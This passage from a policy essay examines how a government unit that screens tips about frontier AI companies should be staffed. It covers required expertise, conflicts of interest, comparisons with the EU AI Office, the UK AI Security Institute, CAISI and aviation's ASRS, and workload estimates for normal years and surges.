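An alert also achieves nothing if its recipient ignores it. A helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators concluded that the FAA had failed to evaluate its own data or act on earlier recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). In March 2026 a jet hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. AviatorDB's *Federal Data Shows 61% Surge in Near-Misses* (2026), a press release from a company that sells aviation data, says people had reported near misses at LaGuardia to ASRS in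 the months before. This is weak evidence of a missed warning, because other busy airports might have similar reports.

A copy of ASRS would suit AI engineers who want to report their own mistakes, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. The engineer whose company changed a score from 64% to 56% would need a different channel, because to check her report an agency has to keep the original, ask her more questions and demand files from the company. An authority could run both channels, but it would need separate staff for each, because engineers would stop admitting mistakes if the person reading about them might open a case the next day.

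### The skills an AI unit needs

Investigating the altered score would take most of the skills the unit needs. A specialist in model evaluation would ask how many attempts the test allowed and whether its questions were in the training data. A biologist or chemist would judge whether the model's answers could help someone who didn't already know how to make the weapon. An investigator would choose which records to request first. A lawyer would establish whether the agency can demand them and whether the law protects the engineer. Someone experienced in protecting sources would check that none of the agency's questions reveals her identity. If the report had concerned a break-in, a computer-security specialist would have to read the logs.

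The unit should have its own staff for any skill that nearly every report requires or that involves knowing who the sender might be. These skills are model evaluation, investigation, law and handling sources. The unit also needs its own security staff because it has to protect its files every day. It can use outside biologists and chemists, because few reports will need them and they can judge a set of test questions without learning anything about the sender. But someone in the unit should know enough science to explain clearly what the specialists are being asked and to notice a poor answer.

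The EU's AI Office is recruiting for most of these skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for specialists in model evaluation, AI security, auditing, and chemical, biological and cyber risks, and for lawyers with experience of investigations. It assigns "triaging incoming communications" to operations specialists, for whom understanding AI is an advantage but not a requirement. This task seems to mainly involve correspondence with companies that the Office supervises. If tips were handled the same way, the first person to read them might not know, for example, why it matters that a model had already seen the test questions.

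### Three ways to organise the expertise

An agency could employ permanent specialists, have generalists read the reports and consult a panel of experts, or hire outside evaluators for each check. The table gives rough judgements of how each option would perform.

| | Permanent specialists | Generalists with a panel on call | Contracted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Days if the experts already have clearance, otherwise weeks or longer | Days under a standing contract, otherwise months |
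| Secrecy | A few people know of the report | Each consultation adds a person | Several people at another organisation know |
| Cost | Full salaries in quiet months too | Low until many reports need an expert | High for each check, little in between |
| Independence | From companies, but less so from the government | Varies with each expert | Doubtful if the evaluator relies on developers for access or income |

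The panel is the cheapest arrangement for a small channel, but it depends on a generalist recognising when a report needs an expert. A generalist who takes "some questions didn't count" for an office quarrel won't call one. The experts may also be too slow, as Meaghan Cheung's lawyers say the SEC's economists were in the Madoff investigation. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office's supervision, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

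Contracted evaluators bring tools and experience that a new unit would take years to build. But there are few such organisations, and the best known already work inside the developers, as METR does at Anthropic. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so its judgement still has value, but an engineer who wants to keep a report secret from Anthropic might prefer that someone else assess it.

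Permanent staff may face pressure from their own employer, the government. In June 2026 the US senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the government had told its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter did not confirm the reports (Budd 2026). A screening unit could face similar pressure if a tip embarrassed a company that ministers wanted to help. A law requiring the unit to publish how many tips it received, checked and closed would make quiet interference harder.

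The agency should probably keep a small permanent unit for the skills that most reports need, with biologists, chemists and extra evaluators on call. It should give the outside experts security clearance in advance, because it may not find a cleared virologist in time if it starts looking on the day a report arrives. In Britain, the ordinary levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence, or ten for the highest level, according to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

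### Who works at the AI bodies now

The AI Office has over 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit share most of the enforcement work, and together they had 71 people in the summer of 2026. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract staff to the two units during 2027, if the budget allows.

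The AI Security Institute and CAISI mainly test models rather than take in reports, but a screening unit would recruit from the same small group of people.

| Body | Staff | Pay or budget | Examples of technical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units | Grades advertised without salaries | Model evaluation, AI security, chemical and biological risk |
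| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | Most offers £65,000 to £145,000 | Cyber evaluation, chemical and biological research |
| US CAISI | No head count available | Operating budget of $15 million | Model evaluation, standards |

Cal OES and the Attorney General take reports about AI in California, but there appears to be no public figure for how many people read them or what those readers are paid. An engineer deciding whether to write to either office can't tell whether an AI specialist will see her report.

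The British figures come from the AI Security Institute and one of its job advertisements. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which came to £24,624 for a research scientist's post at £85,000 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Scientist*). Frontier developers can pay considerably more. The institute's cyber team combines security researchers, machine-learning researchers and engineers (AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*), and the institute has advertised for someone to lead research on chemistry and biology (Built In London's *AI Security Institute*).

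The American think tank IFP considers CAISI's budget too small for the centre's tasks. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. CAISI also brings in guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. This adds expertise quickly, though a guest may have another employer to go back to.

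Recruitment rules can matter as much as pay. The AI Office's contract posts are open only to EU citizens, while the British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. The Office's contracts start at one year and can't exceed six. Someone on a one-year contract has to think about the next job, which might well be at a company the Office supervises. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported earlier that the Office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring and attracted some leading researchers despite its difficulties.

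### When the people who can judge have worked for the company

Experience at a frontier developer is the best preparation for judging claims about such companies. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* notes that the British and American institutes made hiring people with this experience a performance target, and that within three months the British institute had gained over 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chair is a technology investor. Neither fact suggests misconduct, but if the institute received a report about OpenAI, the public would want to know who had read it.

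The direction of a possible bias depends on the connection. A former employee who still holds shares would lose money if a report stopped a release. A rival's employee might gain from it. A researcher whose grant comes from the company may hesitate to confirm a report, while someone who left the company after a quarrel may be too ready to confirm it. A reader with no financial interest may have friends among the four people who saw the 64% score, and those friendships could endanger the engineer more than any shareholding.

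ASRS avoids conflicts of interest mainly by hiring retired pilots. In its job advertisement *Aviation Safety Expert Analyst*, the contractor Craig Technologies asks for ten years' experience, offers $50 an hour for part-time work, and says that retired pilots usually fill the post because of conflicts of interest. This works because a pilot's knowledge stays useful after retirement and there are many retired pilots. But there are very few retired frontier-AI engineers, and someone who left a laboratory three years ago has never tested anything like its current models.

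Stricter rules quickly use up the available experts. Suppose 40 people in a country could judge a claim about a model's help with biological weapons:

- 15 work for a frontier developer now, which leaves 25.
- 4 more left the company named in the report within the past two years, which leaves 21.
- 7 more depend on grants or contracts from a developer, which leaves 14.
- 4 more hold shares in one and can't or won't sell them, which leaves 10.

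If half of the ten eligible people are free in any given week, the agency can choose from five. Requiring people to have left the company at least five years ago, instead of two, might remove another four, leaving six who are eligible and three who are free. These figures are invented, but an agency could make the same count for each field before writing its rules.

Other remedies leave more experts available. The agency can remove the company's name from the test questions before a specialist reads them, though the specialist may guess which model produced the answers. It can ask two reviewers with opposite interests, such as a former employee and a rival's employee, and treat their agreement as stronger evidence than either opinion alone. But employees of rivals should see only material without trade secrets. Every reader should declare jobs, shares, grants and close friendships once a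 year, and again when assigned a report. A reader with shares in the company should not handle the report, because it is easy to find someone else for a first reading.

People with a conflict of interest can also supply facts without deciding the outcome. American accident investigators let manufacturers and airlines take part in their inquiries because the firm that built an aircraft knows it best. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) recommended strengthening this arrangement. An AI regulator could similarly ask the company's engineers to explain why they removed 20 questions, and have someone else judge whether the explanation is good enough. It should involve the engineers only after the company has preserved its records.

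California's AB 1405, a 2026 law that sets up a state register of AI auditors, could help an agency find reviewers. Auditors check whether an organisation has followed a stated rule, so many of them could establish whether the rule for excluding questions existed before the test, but far fewer could judge whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Being on the register doesn't show that an auditor can do either task well, has security clearance or is available at short notice. Auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, so the agency should ask for a list of recent clients before it tells an auditor which company the report concerns.

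### How many people 200 reports would occupy

Suppose a channel receives 200 reports a year. Two people each spend four hours on every report, studying it, writing back with questions and recording a decision. Fifteen reports then need a week of one expert's time, and three need a team of four for a month. A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, as in the estimate for the SEC.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
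|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 200 × 2 × 4 | 1,600 |
| Week-long checks | 15 × 40 | 600 |
| Month-long checks | 3 × 4 × 160 | 1,920 |
| Total | | 4,120 |

That comes to 2.3 full-time posts. Nearly half the work comes from three reports, so the estimate depends heavily on how long those take. If each took two months instead of one, the unit would need 3.4 posts. Doubling only the reading time, to eight hours, would raise the estimate from 2.3 posts to 3.2.

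Two or three people could work enough hours over the year, but they could not run the unit because they wouldn't have all the skills and a month-long check needs four people at once. If the year's three long checks begin at random times, there is a little over a 40% chance that at least two will overlap. Six people is a more realistic minimum, perhaps two model evaluators, a security specialist, an investigator, a lawyer and someone responsible for sources, with biologists and chemists on call. When four of them are on a long check, the other two can read new reports.

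### A tenfold surge

After a public incident, reports might arrive at ten times the usual rate for three months. Surges can be even larger. After the 737 Max panel blowout, the FAA received reports about Boeing at more than 25 times the previous year's rate.

The AI channel would receive 500 reports in those three months instead of 50. With the usual mix of checks, these would take 10,300 hours, but six people have only 2,700 hours in a quarter. The unit would end the surge 7,600 hours behind. Once reports returned to normal, it could clear about 1,670 of those hours each quarter, so catching up would take nearly 14 months. In that time, evidence could disappear and another incident might happen.

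A surge would probably include many duplicate reports, which reduces the work. Suppose 300 of the 500 reports describe the same incident and add nothing new. Software can group them, and one person can confirm each match in half an hour. The other 200 need the usual treatment, and the incident needs a month-long check.

| Work during the surge | Hours |
|---|---|
| Confirming 300 repeated reports | 150 |
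| Reading the other 200 twice | 1,600 |
| Their week-long and month-long checks | 2,520 |
| A month-long check of the incident | 640 |
| Total | 4,910 |

The six could read everything in 1,750 hours and would have 950 left. That would cover the incident and seven of the fifteen week-long checks, but none of the three other checks that take a month each. One of those three might involve the most serious report of the year, about a different company that nobody is watching because of the incident.

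To do all the work, the unit would need another 2,210 hours, or about five more people for the three months. It should keep a list of cleared outside experts who have already signed contracts. If a third of them have a conflict of interest in a given case and half of the rest are busy, a list of twenty would provide six or seven. The experts would need a practice case every year so that they already know how to do things like open an encrypted file when a real case begins.

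### The objection that the unit would be idle

In a normal year, six people would have 10,800 working hours and 4,120 hours of reports to handle, so they would be busy 38% of the time. A finance ministry might reasonably question paying for the rest. At a salary of £105,000, the middle of the British institute's range, plus a pension contribution of up to 29%, six specialists would cost about £810,000 a year. The 2.3 posts needed to cover the hours would cost about £310,000. The spare capacity would therefore cost about £500,000 a year, before equipment and offices.

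The unit needs some of that spare time to respond quickly, as the queueing example showed. A unit of two or three people also couldn't begin a month-long check without borrowing staff. If a prompt check stops one release a decade that would have done £5 million of damage, the damage avoided would cover the extra cost.

When few reports are coming in, the staff can re-read closed ones, write test questions that no model has seen, and agree with companies in advance on how to hand over records. Most importantly, they can evaluate models, because a specialist who never tests models will soon be unable to judge other people's tests. ASRS analysts' reports also go into a newsletter and research studies, which can wait when something urgent comes in.

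An agency could go further and place the screening unit inside a body that evaluates models full-time. This would keep the staff busy between reports and make recruitment easier. But if that body relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, its managers may not want to pursue a tip that could end that access. Staff could also neglect reports, since evaluations have deadlines and most reports come to nothing. To prevent this, the agency could give the unit its own head and budget, require its staff to leave other work when a report needs them, and publish how long reports wait before anyone reads them.
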